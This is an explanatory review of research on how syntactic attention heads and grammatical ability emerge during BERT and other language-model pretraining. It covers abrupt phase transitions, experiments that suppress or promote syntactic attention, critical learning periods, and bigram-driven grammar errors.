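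BERT splits some words into several tokens, so the researchers added up the attention weights going to a word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them.

Because heads specialise, the researchers chose the head that found the parent most often for each relation, such as determiner or direct object, and counted only that head's guesses. The Unlabeled Attachment Score (UAS) is the share of all links that these chosen heads get right:

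UAS = Σ (correct guesses by the best head for relation R) / Σ (links of type R), both summed over all relations R

Suppose a text has 60 determiner links and 40 object links. One head finds the correct parent for 54 of the determiners and 8 of the objects, and another finds it for 12 determiners and 30 objects. UAS uses the better head for each type of link, so it is (54 + 30)/100, or 84%, although the better head overall gets only 62% of the links right on its own.

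This makes UAS a generous measure. It uses annotators' relation labels to choose which attention head to score for each word. It also gives credit to heads that only look at a neighbouring word, which can find many syntactic parents without tracking grammar, as Clark and colleagues' fixed-distance comparison showed. Such heads could account for part of a jump in UAS.

### Two turning points

Chen and colleagues trained the 12-layer BERT-base three times from different random seeds on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus. At each step, the model processed 256 sequences of 512 tokens with 15% of the tokens hidden. They planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because some runs became numerically unstable after that. They scored UAS on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents and tested grammar with BLiMP.

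To date a sharp upward turn in a curve f, they looked for the step t at which the slope increases most:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps, such as 5,000. If UAS were 10% at step 15,000, 12% at 20,000, 40% at 25,000 and 44% at 30,000, the value would be 28 − 2 = 26 points at step 20,000 and 4 − 28 = −24 points at step 25,000, so the break would be at step 20,000. The formula can date a jump, but it returns a break for every curve, even a smooth one, so evidence that the change was abrupt has to come from the shape of the curves.

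In all three runs, UAS rose almost entirely within one brief window, at about the same step. Chen and colleagues call this abrupt rise the structure onset. At the same time, the loss began to drop steeply and performance began to improve on most of the tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which the model receives some extra training. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept falling. During this second part of the drop, average BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, at what they call the capabilities onset. Later training added little to BLiMP accuracy, which averaged 74% at step 100,000 and 75% at step 300,000, although the loss fell from 1.77 to 1.55 between those steps.

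The averages hide differences between BLiMP categories and between runs. Most categories improved clearly at the capabilities onset, but accuracy in some fell at the structure onset. After UAS had risen, it was less stable in some runs than in others.

Chen and colleagues infer that grammatical ability depends on SAS. They compare this to chess, where language models learn to propose legal moves before they can find a checkmate in one. SAS consistently forms before BLiMP accuracy rises, which fits their claim, but the same order could occur if both depended on a third development and BLiMP accuracy responded more slowly. Testing the claim requires interfering with SAS during training, which they also did.

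### A brief rise in complexity

Between the two onsets, the intrinsic dimension of the vectors inside BERT, one measure of their complexity, briefly rose. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although locating a point on it in space takes three coordinates.

Chen and colleagues estimated the dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly through d dimensions, the number within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that just reaches the second-nearest, so

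share of points whose second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first = x⁻ᵈ

In one dimension, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. We can therefore estimate the dimension, d, from the observed distances. Here the points were the vectors that BERT produces for a special marker at the start of each input.

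Intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, steeply so just before the structure onset. It then rose until about the capabilities onset, after which it fell again. Chen and colleagues call the rise a memorisation phase, in which the model quickly takes in information that it later compresses. They take these terms from information bottleneck theory, which holds that networks generalise by discarding irrelevant detail about their inputs. They also interpret the steep fall before the structure onset as a sign that SAS is a simple solution.

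The rise is evidence that the model's internal representations changed in character between the onsets, but calling this "memorisation" is an interpretation. The measure describes one vector per input, so it can't show that the model was storing particular facts or phrases. A second measure, the squared length of the gradient, also rose sharply after the structure onset and stopped rising at the capabilities onset. This is weaker support than it seems, because a large gradient is expected while the loss is falling fast. Under plain gradient descent, each small step lowers the loss by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient. BERT's optimizer is more complicated, but the length of the gradient and how fast the loss falls are still not independent. A third measure, the overall size of the weights, grew throughout training and began growing faster only at the capabilities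 onset.

### Could the jump be an artefact?

Some apparent jumps in ability come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Suppose a head's weight on the correct parent rises gradually from 0.20 to 0.30 while its weight on a competing word stays at 0.25. The head's prediction switches from wrong to right when the first weight passes 0.25, without any sudden change inside the network. If this happens for many words at about the same time, UAS will jump.

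Chen and colleagues therefore replaced UAS with the average of the largest attention weights between grammatically linked words, which has no threshold, and it still rose abruptly. They also replaced BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of the acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and again found a clear break. The attention result is stronger evidence of a sudden change, because p/(p + q) is still close to a threshold when the two probabilities are far apart. It is already 0.993 when their natural logarithms differ by 5. The training loss is also evidence of a sudden change, since it is continuous and drops steeply in the same window.

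The step size increased only until step 10,000 and then declined steadily, so the schedule gives no reason to think the breaks appeared because the model learned more per step by taking longer ones. By contrast, the sudden improvement in the small Pythia model with the German neuron coincided with the warm-up. The researchers also plotted the curves against three measures of how far the weights had moved, instead of the number of steps: the weights' overall size, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they had taken. The breaks remained in all three. The path length is only approximate, because it joins saved checkpoints with straight lines and misses any detours between them.

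Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have traced some sudden transitions to poor training settings, and that the jump they found might disappear with a better architecture and optimizer. They did not vary these settings to test this possibility.

The MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models trained and released by another group, give this objection some support. Five of them have intermediate checkpoints, and in those runs UAS rose and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy seems to have made most of its gains by then too. The models also reached a slightly lower loss and a slightly higher BLiMP average than Chen and colleagues' own, so the long wait before the jump may be partly due to a less effective setup. The MultiBERTs show the same general pattern of a rapid rise followed by a plateau, but their checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the rise was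 sudden or whether UAS began to rise sharply before BLiMP did.

### Why attention might change abruptly

Transformers that have to learn where to attend often improve suddenly after a long plateau. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a BERT model to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers, a masked task without grammar. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly, with no change in the training settings. At first, the model only copied the masked input. After the drop, it predicted the missing entries accurately, and its attention heads showed patterns that made sense for the task.

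Attention can change gradually even when the loss drops suddenly. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that had to add up neighbouring numbers in a list. The first answer was a copy of the first number, and the model learned this quickly while failing on the other answers. Gopalani and Hu knew which positions the head should attend to, so they could track the share of attention that went there. This share was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved.

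They also found that multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, while reducing that attention lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when they gave the model already trained attention weights and token vectors and trained only the remaining layers. Starting with an already trained feed-forward layer did not help. In this task, then, attention was the bottleneck, and it improved gradually before the loss fell much.

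BERT may behave similarly, with heads gradually attending more to grammatical neighbours before step 20,000. The continuous attention measure is evidence against a long gradual build-up, because it also rises abruptly. But it records only the largest weight that any of the 144 heads gives to each link, so it could miss small changes spread over many heads.

### What came before the jump?

Chen and colleagues did not test whether BERT predicts like a bigram model before syntax arrives, as they never compared its predictions with those of a unigram or bigram model. The evidence that masked models go through such stages comes from Chang and Bergen, who did not measure SAS. Together, the two studies suggest that the n-gram stages come before the structure onset, but neither study made both measurements on the same model.

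The test with short fragments of real documents measures how well BERT uses a short context. At the structure onset, the average probability BERT gave the hidden token rose sharply for every number of visible tokens tested, apparently at the same time.

Performance on even the shortest fragments improved at the structure onset, so either BERT was still learning local statistics when SAS appeared, or SAS helps with local prediction as well. Neither possibility fits a neat division into a finished n-gram period and a later syntactic one. However, very short fragments are unlike the 512-token inputs BERT was trained on, so some of the improvement could reflect better handling of unusual inputs. The timing is also approximate. Chen and colleagues note that their checkpoints were too far apart at this stage to distinguish one jump from several in quick succession.

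### The same order in autoregressive models

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the BERT result alongside induction heads as an example of heads specialising abruptly. The closest thing to a replication is in autoregressive models. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied why language models' surprisals start to predict human reading times less well partway through training. As part of this, they tracked UAS and BLiMP in three Pythia models and in GPT-2-style models with at most two layers.

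In Pythia, UAS jumped at about 512 million tokens and BLiMP accuracy began a sudden rise immediately afterwards, the same order as in BERT. But in the small GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy was already climbing steeply from 4 million tokens. It paused between about 32 and 64 million tokens, when UAS jumped, and then climbed again. Some of what BLiMP measures therefore improved before SAS appeared, which is not surprising, since even a 5-gram model scores above chance on BLiMP.

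These results are stronger evidence for the order of the jumps than for their abruptness. Aoyama and Wilcox dated each jump by the first checkpoint at which the score passed a chosen threshold, which a gradually rising score would also pass. The amount of training text doubles between their early checkpoints. In the unmodified two-layer model, UAS rose between 16 and 64 million tokens, so the model had processed four times as much text by the end of the rise as at the start. In BERT, the amount of training increased by only half between the start and end of the steep part of the loss curve.

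Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so 512 million tokens is roughly step 256. Syntactic attention thus seems to appear at about the time when Pythia's loss on bigram text stopped falling and began to rise in the tests of Belrose and colleagues. The checkpoints are too sparse to show which change came first.

Models learn subject-verb agreement a little later. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model scored a point only if it preferred "is" after the first and "are" after the second. At steps 256 and 512, the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject, and all scored below 2%. The median score was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training (step 143,000).

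The scoring exaggerates the jump somewhat. If a model gives "is" a much higher probability than "are" after "keys", its score doesn't improve as the gap narrows, only when "are" overtakes "is". But going from almost zero to near-perfect scores in under 1,500 steps is still fast, and it happened in all ten runs.

Not every ability that depends on attention appears at a similar time across runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, but at very different steps in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it recovered most of the improvement. These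 tests each used a single example, whereas UAS and BLiMP average over thousands of items. Averaging could make the timing look more regular than it is for any one construction, and three runs of BERT are too few to rule out an occasional late run.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small autoregressive models for 2,000 steps and sorted BLiMP test pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence had occurred word for word in the training text. In five BLiMP sets, the models reached 80% accuracy on pairs with a familiar phrase before reaching it on the others. The delay was short for regular subject–verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such large delays. The researchers selected sets in which a delay would be measurable, and a sixth eligible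 set showed none, so the results don't establish how common the pattern is. They suggest that a rise in BLiMP accuracy can begin with familiar strings and only later reflect a more general rule.

### Heads that match grammar and heads that matter

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or loss across the 25 fully trained MultiBERTs. (The paper gives R² values of −317 and −2,821, which can't be squared correlations, so the scatter plots are the better evidence.) This counts against the idea that more syntactic attention always means better grammar. But we can't infer much from it about whether a model needs some SAS to learn grammar, because all 25 had it by the end of training.

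A head's attention can also match grammar without having much influence on the model's predictions. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) examined four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. They used sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed, and forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. On a scale from 0 (the model treats the wrong noun as the subject) to 1 (it treats the true subject as the subject), the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly followed the true subject.

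Redirecting four random heads instead had a similar effect on the choice between the two words. On a measure that used the whole next-word distribution, redirecting the subject–verb heads had a somewhat larger effect than redirecting random ones. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may reach the prediction by other routes, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. They could not test the second idea because OpenAI has not released GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints.

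Pythia's public checkpoints show that the heads responsible for agreement change during training. In a one-billion-parameter model, Yao and colleagues found that two heads in the last layer carried nearly all the information about the subject's number at first. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it stayed so until training ended. None of the models they studied had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000. The number of neurons needed to control agreement also tended to shrink, although accuracy hardly changed.

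UAS can stay level through a handover of this kind, because it is calculated at each checkpoint from whichever head is then best for each relation. The plateau after the structure onset in BERT therefore does not show that the heads that formed in the jump are still the ones tracking syntactic relations 200,000 steps later.

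## What happens when syntactic attention is suppressed or encouraged?

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training makes BERT much worse at grammar, and encouraging it throughout makes BERT worse at most other things. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps does no lasting harm and may speed up learning slightly. Chen and colleagues found this by intervening on Syntactic Attention Structure (SAS) during training instead of in a finished model.

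These experiments suppress SAS, which is a structured mechanism, and none of the runs removed unigram or bigram statistics from the training data. They therefore don't test n-gram-like prediction, though the two are easy to confuse because such a test would also suppress something a model learns early.

### A penalty on attention between related words

Chen and colleagues added an extra term, called a regulariser, to BERT's usual loss:

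loss = masked-prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j), summed over all pairs of grammatically linked words i and j

Here γ(i, j) is the largest weight that any of the 144 heads puts on word j when it updates word i, plus the largest weight that any of them puts on i when it updates j. The links came from spaCy, an automatic parser.

If λ is positive, strong attention between linked words adds to the total loss, so training suppresses that attention. If λ is negative, the same attention lowers the loss, so training promotes it. If λ is zero, BERT trains as usual.

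Suppose that, in "the keys to the cabinet are", the largest weight any head puts on "keys" when updating "are" is 0.7, and the largest any head puts on "are" when updating "keys" is 0.3. Then γ, the sum of the two, is 1. With λ at 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for temporary suppression, this link adds only 0.001 to the loss. But an input of 512 tokens can contain about 400 links, each with a γ of up to 2, so the penalty for the whole input could reach 0.8. A penalty that size is a strong incentive against syntactic attention if the masked-prediction loss is averaged over hidden tokens, because that average is about 1.8 for an ordinary BERT by step 100,000.

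Because the penalty depends on the largest weight, it acts mainly against specialised heads. In one direction of a link, a single head with a weight of 0.9 adds 0.9 to γ, while 144 heads that each have a weight of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. Information can also pass between two linked words through a third word without penalty. A "suppressed" model can therefore still use grammatical relations, but it can't easily dedicate a head to one.

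### Suppression and promotion throughout training

Chen and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives the averages, with GLUE and BLiMP scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of SAS | Loss, step 100,000 | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, step 300,000 | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
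| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens. With 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, the correct figure is about 13 billion.)

Suppression kept the Unlabeled Attachment Score (UAS) low, but this only confirms that the penalty worked, since UAS is calculated from the attention weights that the penalty targets. The suppressed models' BLiMP scores are more informative, and they were well below the baseline at both checkpoints. These models also showed no clear structure onset or capabilities onset.

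General weakness can't fully explain why the suppressed models did worse on grammar. At step 300,000, their loss was 1.76, almost the same as the baseline's 1.77 at step 100,000, but their BLiMP average was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the baseline at that earlier step. Warstadt and colleagues' 5-gram model scored about the same as the suppressed models on BLiMP. On GLUE, the suppressed models nearly caught up with the baseline. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs SAS for certain abilities but eventually develops other ways to support some of them.

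Promoting SAS had almost the opposite effect. BLiMP scores were as good as the baseline's, but loss and GLUE scores were far worse. The loss was 2.39, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the hidden token, compared with 17% for the baseline. Promotion lowered the loss early in training but raised it later.

This result suggests that too much syntactic attention is harmful, but it doesn't show that the SAS BERT develops on its own is. A negative λ rewards attention between linked words whether or not it helps prediction, so the model can lower its total loss by taking attention away from more useful words. The result also shows that grammar scores can stay high while the model's general predictions get worse.

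### How strong is the case that grammar depends on SAS?

The intervention is much better evidence than the order of the two onsets in ordinary training, because a common cause could produce both onsets. Chen and colleagues also shifted the structure onset by suppressing SAS for different lengths of time, and they report that the capabilities onset consistently followed the structure onset. They acknowledge that the penalty might affect something closely related to SAS instead of SAS itself.

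One candidate is attention to nearby words, because grammatically linked words are often adjacent. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", five of the eight links join neighbours, such as "the" and "keys". Two more join words with one word between them, and only the link between "keys" and "are" is longer. Penalising grammatical attention therefore also penalises much local attention. Training another model with a penalty on attention between unlinked words at the same distances could separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues did not run this control.

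Aoyama and Wilcox later trained two-layer GPT-2-style autoregressive models on 10 billion tokens with a similar penalty. With λ at 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With λ at 0.01, it hardly rose at all. Stronger penalties lowered BLiMP accuracy from about the point where UAS jumped in the unpenalised model. Sustained suppression therefore harms autoregressive models as well as masked ones. Despite their lower grammar scores, the penalised models' surprisals tended to predict human reading times better than the ordinary model's did. Aoyama and Wilcox kept the penalty on throughout training, so their results don't show the effect of brief suppression.

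A network may need specialised heads while it learns grammar but not afterwards. Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2's subject–verb heads may have been needed during training and then become vestigial. Permanent suppression can't test this idea, because it removes SAS both during training and when the model's grammar is measured. A direct test would introduce the penalty only after SAS had formed and BLiMP accuracy had risen.

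### Ending the suppression at different times

Suppressing SAS at the start of training doesn't hurt, which is surprising if SAS is necessary for grammar. Chen and colleagues suppressed SAS for varying numbers of steps, then set λ to zero and continued training. They compared most of the models at step 100,000.

Brief suppression made the structure onset come earlier and the jump in UAS larger. With longer suppression, the jump came later and was smaller, until there was no clear jump. BERT did not develop SAS in the usual abrupt way if suppression continued past around step 6,000, when the loss of the permanently suppressed models began to fall sharply. Chen and colleagues call the start of this fall the alternative strategy onset, because they believe the models are learning another way to predict words.

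Models did worst on loss, GLUE and BLiMP when Chen and colleagues stopped suppressing syntactic attention during the alternative strategy onset. Models released from suppression earlier or later did better, even those suppressed for longer. The models released during the onset also had the lowest scores in every BLiMP category except ellipsis, which covers sentences that leave out a repeated word. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured each model exactly 50,000 steps after its release, so the later models' results were not simply due to having less time to recover.

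Chen and colleagues infer that it is dangerous to change the training objective during a sudden transition. That is plausible, but the releases also came at different points in the learning-rate warm-up, which ended at step 10,000. If the learning rate increased linearly, as is usual, it was at 30% of its maximum for a release at step 3,000 and 60% for one at step 6,000. They did not vary the warm-up, so they can't rule out that some of the difference comes from the learning rate at release.

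A shrinking step size and a shortage of text are less likely explanations for the missing SAS. The step size declined after the warm-up, but the schedule lasted a million steps, so it was still above 90% of its maximum at step 100,000. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found in *Attention Head Specialization* that a smaller BERT forms syntactic heads only if its dataset is large enough, but here the models that failed to develop SAS had the same corpus as the baseline.

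### A small gain that fades

The evidence is thin for the best-known result from these experiments, that BERT can improve if it doesn't learn SAS too early. At step 100,000, the models in which SAS had been suppressed for 3,000 steps had a loss 0.02 lower than the baseline's, which raises the typical probability of the hidden token from about 17.0% to 17.4%. The GLUE average was the same, and the difference on BLiMP was within the margin of error.

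Chen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in loss. Each of the two averages comes from three runs and has a standard error of 0.01. With these rounded figures, the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. That would not normally be significant with so few runs, so the reported significance must depend on the unrounded values.

The way they chose the 3,000-step setting is a bigger concern. They tried several release times, selected the one with the lowest test loss at step 100,000, and then reported that same loss as evidence of the benefit. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it really is. It would be fairer to train new models with the chosen setting and compare them with new baselines.

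By step 300,000, the advantage had disappeared, and both versions had an average loss of 1.55. Brief suppression at most made BERT learn faster, though it may also have had a lasting effect on the model's predictions. The researchers compared output distributions using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Late in training, the distance between briefly suppressed and baseline models levelled off above the distance between baseline models with different seeds.

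It is also unclear why brief suppression makes the later jump in UAS larger. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative strategy competes with SAS, but they also suggest that patterns learned during suppression give BERT better features for acquiring SAS. Both could be true if the alternative strategy helps in small amounts but interferes once established. Step 3,000 is well before the alternative strategy's onset at step 6,000, so something other than the completed strategy helped these models, and the experiments don't identify it.

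### What the suppressed model learns instead

Chen and colleagues propose that the alternative strategy uses the meaning of words across a long stretch of text instead of local grammatical structure. Their main evidence comes from the test with short fragments of documents. In the permanently suppressed models, predictions began to improve for the longest fragments at the alternative strategy onset, then for progressively shorter ones. The baseline had apparently improved at all lengths at once.

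They describe this as unstructured n-gram modelling, but they did not compare the predictions with n-gram counts. The predictions also improved for long contexts before short ones, whereas models usually learn unigrams first, then bigrams and longer n-grams.

The order could also come from general improvement, which might appear first on long fragments because they are the most like the model's training inputs. The baseline may have gone through a similar sequence unnoticed, because its checkpoints were more widely spaced.

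The other evidence comes from attention weights. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, and a word's position was a poorer guide to how much it received. The penalty would directly produce part of this change, since many of the penalised links join neighbouring words. The change shows that the models attend more to distant words, but not that they use them well.

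Chen and colleagues add that the suppressed models still concentrated their attention on a few words, which were not necessarily nearby. They measured this with entropy, which is zero bits if all the attention goes to one word and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. The paper is inconsistent about the result. In the main discussion, the suppressed models have higher entropy, which would mean more diffuse attention, but in the graph's caption they have lower entropy, which fits Chen and colleagues' interpretation.

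The researchers compare a model under early suppression to a bag-of-words model. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that the alternative strategy is quite simple. In a basic bag-of-words model, each visible word separately makes a hidden word more or less likely. For example, "goalkeeper" and "referee" might each raise the probability of "football", wherever they appear. Like bigrams, these are two-token interactions, but the tokens can be far apart. Choshen and colleagues found that ordinary networks also resemble bag-of-words models early in training.

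### Suppressing SAS is not suppressing n-grams

The alternative strategy may therefore rely on low-order statistics at least as much as SAS does. Chen and colleagues treat SAS as the simple solution, arguing that a mechanism people can interpret must be simplistic, and they connect this to networks' tendency to learn simple functions first. The distributional simplicity bias instead concerns how many tokens a statistic involves. A head that finds a verb's subject past several other nouns is easy to describe, but a table of neighbouring pairs can't reproduce what it does.

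The penalty applies only to attention weights between linked words, not to predictions of common words or common pairs. It does not directly affect unigram prediction, because the output layer can learn word frequencies without attention.

Suppression could make some bigrams harder to use, because a masked model has to use attention to find out which words are next to a hidden one. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the penalty applies to attention between "the" and "cabinet", which are syntactically linked, but not between "to" and "the", which aren't. This possible side effect is a reason to be cautious about the BERT results, but the experiment still isn't a test of removing bigrams, because the penalty exempts many adjacent pairs and also covers links between distant words.

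The side effect is smaller in the models of Aoyama and Wilcox, which are autoregressive and so need no attention to predict bigrams. The models' grammar scores still fell under the penalty, so the loss of bigram information is unlikely to be the main reason suppressing SAS harms grammar. The models might still have lost some ability to use trigrams and longer strings, for which attention to nearby words matters.

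The gain after 3,000 steps came from delaying a structured mechanism, while the training data still contained every word frequency and word pair. The gain therefore doesn't show that models benefit from skipping an n-gram-like phase. To learn whether early n-gram statistics help or harm later learning, researchers have to remove or discount those statistics.

### Is there a critical period for syntax?

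A critical learning period is a stage early in development when a temporary deficit does permanent damage. Kittens that can't see through one eye during the first months of life may never develop normal vision in it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the training photographs for a number of epochs (passes through the data), then restored the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error could reach three times the normal level.

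Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues argue that this is because noise contains no information about real images, while a network trained on blurred images learns that there is no fine detail to find. The critical period also appeared with a constant step size and with the Adam optimizer.

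BERT's failure to develop SAS after long suppression looks similar. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the alternative strategy onset seems to end a critical learning period. In an appendix, however, they write that the model learned the behaviours they suppressed early as soon as training permitted, so the phases would not count as critical periods. In another appendix, they conclude that the critical period they observed does not hold at scale, because the benefit of brief suppression disappears by step 300,000.

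These statements make more sense if they refer to different results. Models recovered immediately from short suppression, so suppressing SAS for the first 3,000 steps did no permanent damage. A critical period involves lasting harm, so the advantage that faded is not an example of one. Only long suppression could reveal a critical period for SAS, and the evidence on long suppression is incomplete. The paper's comparison at step 300,000 includes models suppressed for 3,000 steps and models suppressed throughout, but none released after the alternative strategy onset. Achille and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks long enough after removing the deficit for performance to settle at a final level. It is not known whether BERT would develop SAS after long suppression if it trained for several hundred thousand more steps.

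Later work on image classifiers suggests that the damage may be partly reversible. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the main experiment and reports that restarting the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, reduces the damage. A similar restart could test whether BERT has lost the ability to form syntactic heads or only needs larger training steps to move away from its alternative strategy.

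Competition between strategies would be a natural explanation if the effect in BERT is real. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and it links feature learning to competition between sources of information. The periods depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. Even a simple network can therefore lose the ability to learn something later in training, but the analysis does not cover attention or language.

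### Can interpretable structure be a harmful prior?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that systems built on human knowledge of a domain eventually lose to general methods with large amounts of data. Based on their results, Chen and colleagues suggest that even structure a network learns by itself can act as a harmful prior (an assumption that steers later learning in the wrong direction) if it matches how human experts describe the domain. They reason that structure people can interpret is too simple to capture the phenomenon fully, and that a network that adopts it early may neglect better strategies.

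The results give this argument only limited support. Delaying SAS brought a tiny, temporary gain, while preventing it altogether raised the loss by 0.21 at step 300,000 and made the model much worse at grammar. If SAS were mainly an obstacle, preventing it should have helped. The poor results from promoting SAS show that forcing attention into a particular pattern is harmful, but they would look much the same if natural SAS were entirely beneficial.

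Experiments that build syntax into a model support the same conclusion. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained autoregressive models on sentences with markers for their grammatical phrases, such as "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)". Some models could attend to any earlier token, while others had their attention restricted by rules based on the phrase structure. The table compares three models with about 100 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

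| Model | BLiMP | Summarisation score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70.8 | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Phrase markers, unrestricted attention | 81.0 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| Phrase markers, strictly restricted attention | 83.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 |

Like BERT with SAS promoted, the model with strictly restricted attention was better at grammar and worse at the other tasks. But the model with phrase markers and unrestricted attention improved on all three measures, so the damage came from restricting attention rather than from explicit syntax.

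The advantage on other tasks did not last at larger scale. Phrase markers make each text longer, which gives the model more computation per word, so Wang and colleagues compared their best syntactic model, at a billion parameters, with one that had meaningless pause tokens between the words. The two had similar average accuracy on 11 practical tasks, although the syntactic model still did better on tests of grammar. This supports a mild version of Sutton's argument, that human descriptions of syntax stop helping much as models grow, but not the stronger claim that such structure limits a model's performance.

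## Do early frequency and bigram habits leave lasting errors?

Models keep making some errors that word frequencies or word pairs would predict, but nobody has shown that the early phase causes them. Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a small model gets about a third of BLiMP's sets wrong early in training and still gets them wrong at the end. In the other, models first choose whichever name is more common in the training text, but soon stop doing so.

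### A third of BLiMP, wrong from early on

Manna and colleagues trained a model with the same design as OPT, Meta's family of autoregressive transformers. They used BabyLM, a 100-million-word corpus meant to be closer to a child's experience of language than the much larger ones used for commercial models. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they compared the total perplexity of the acceptable sentences with that of the unacceptable ones (lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better). They noted which total was lower, on average, over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%.

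The model favoured the acceptable sentences in both periods on 34 sets. On nine, it was wrong in the first period and right in the second, and on no set did the reverse happen. On 24, it was wrong in both periods, although by the last five checkpoints it was right on one of these, which tests verb agreement with irregular plurals.

Manna and colleagues explain the lasting errors with what they call the Bigram Hypothesis. Early in training, the model predicts roughly like a bigram model, which fits the phases that Michaelov and colleagues found. If bigram statistics strongly favour the unacceptable sentence at that stage, the model settles into the wrong preference, and the pressure to correct it comes late and is weak.

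Their main example is a pair of sentences:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to. (acceptable)
- Patrick is about to talk to. (unacceptable)

"Talk to" needs an object. "Patrick" supplies it in "Patrick is irritating to talk to", but nothing does in "Patrick is about to talk to". A bigram model can't detect this because both sentences end with the same word pairs. In the Corpus of Contemporary American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, while "to" is only about three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about". A bigram model would therefore assign the unacceptable sentence about 216 times (649/3) the probability of the acceptable one. Manna and colleagues calculate average bigram perplexities of 96.1 for the unacceptable sentence and 1,351.2 for the acceptable one.

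A network that uses more context can make up the difference at the full stop, which is natural after "irritating to talk to" and very strange after "about to talk to". If its other predictions match the bigram model's, it has to give the full stop more than 216 times as much probability in the first sentence as in the second. It could add this longer-range correction without unlearning that "is about" is a common pair or giving up its other bigrams.

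### How well do bigrams predict the errors?

Manna and colleagues set aside ten of the 24 persistently wrong sets. Five showed too small a difference in perplexity to judge, and five compared badly matched sentences. One of the badly matched sets contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to". The bigram perplexity of the part that differs is 5,112.0 for the first and 83.8 for the second, mostly because the test's designers happened to use rare verbs in the acceptable sentences. They argue that the contrast between "irritating" and "about" is different, because words like "about" combine with almost any event and so will always be more frequent.

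The hypothesis fits 12 of the remaining 14 sets. It also fits all 30 of the always-right sets considered suitable, where bigrams should favour the acceptable sentence.

The 42 out of 44 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers judged each set by inspection, with a few corpus checks, when they already knew which sets the model had got wrong. Some of the judgements are loose. One of the 12 successes relies on trigrams and is marked with question marks in their table. They planned to test every set with a bigram model built from the BabyLM text, but the March 2026 paper contains no results from one.

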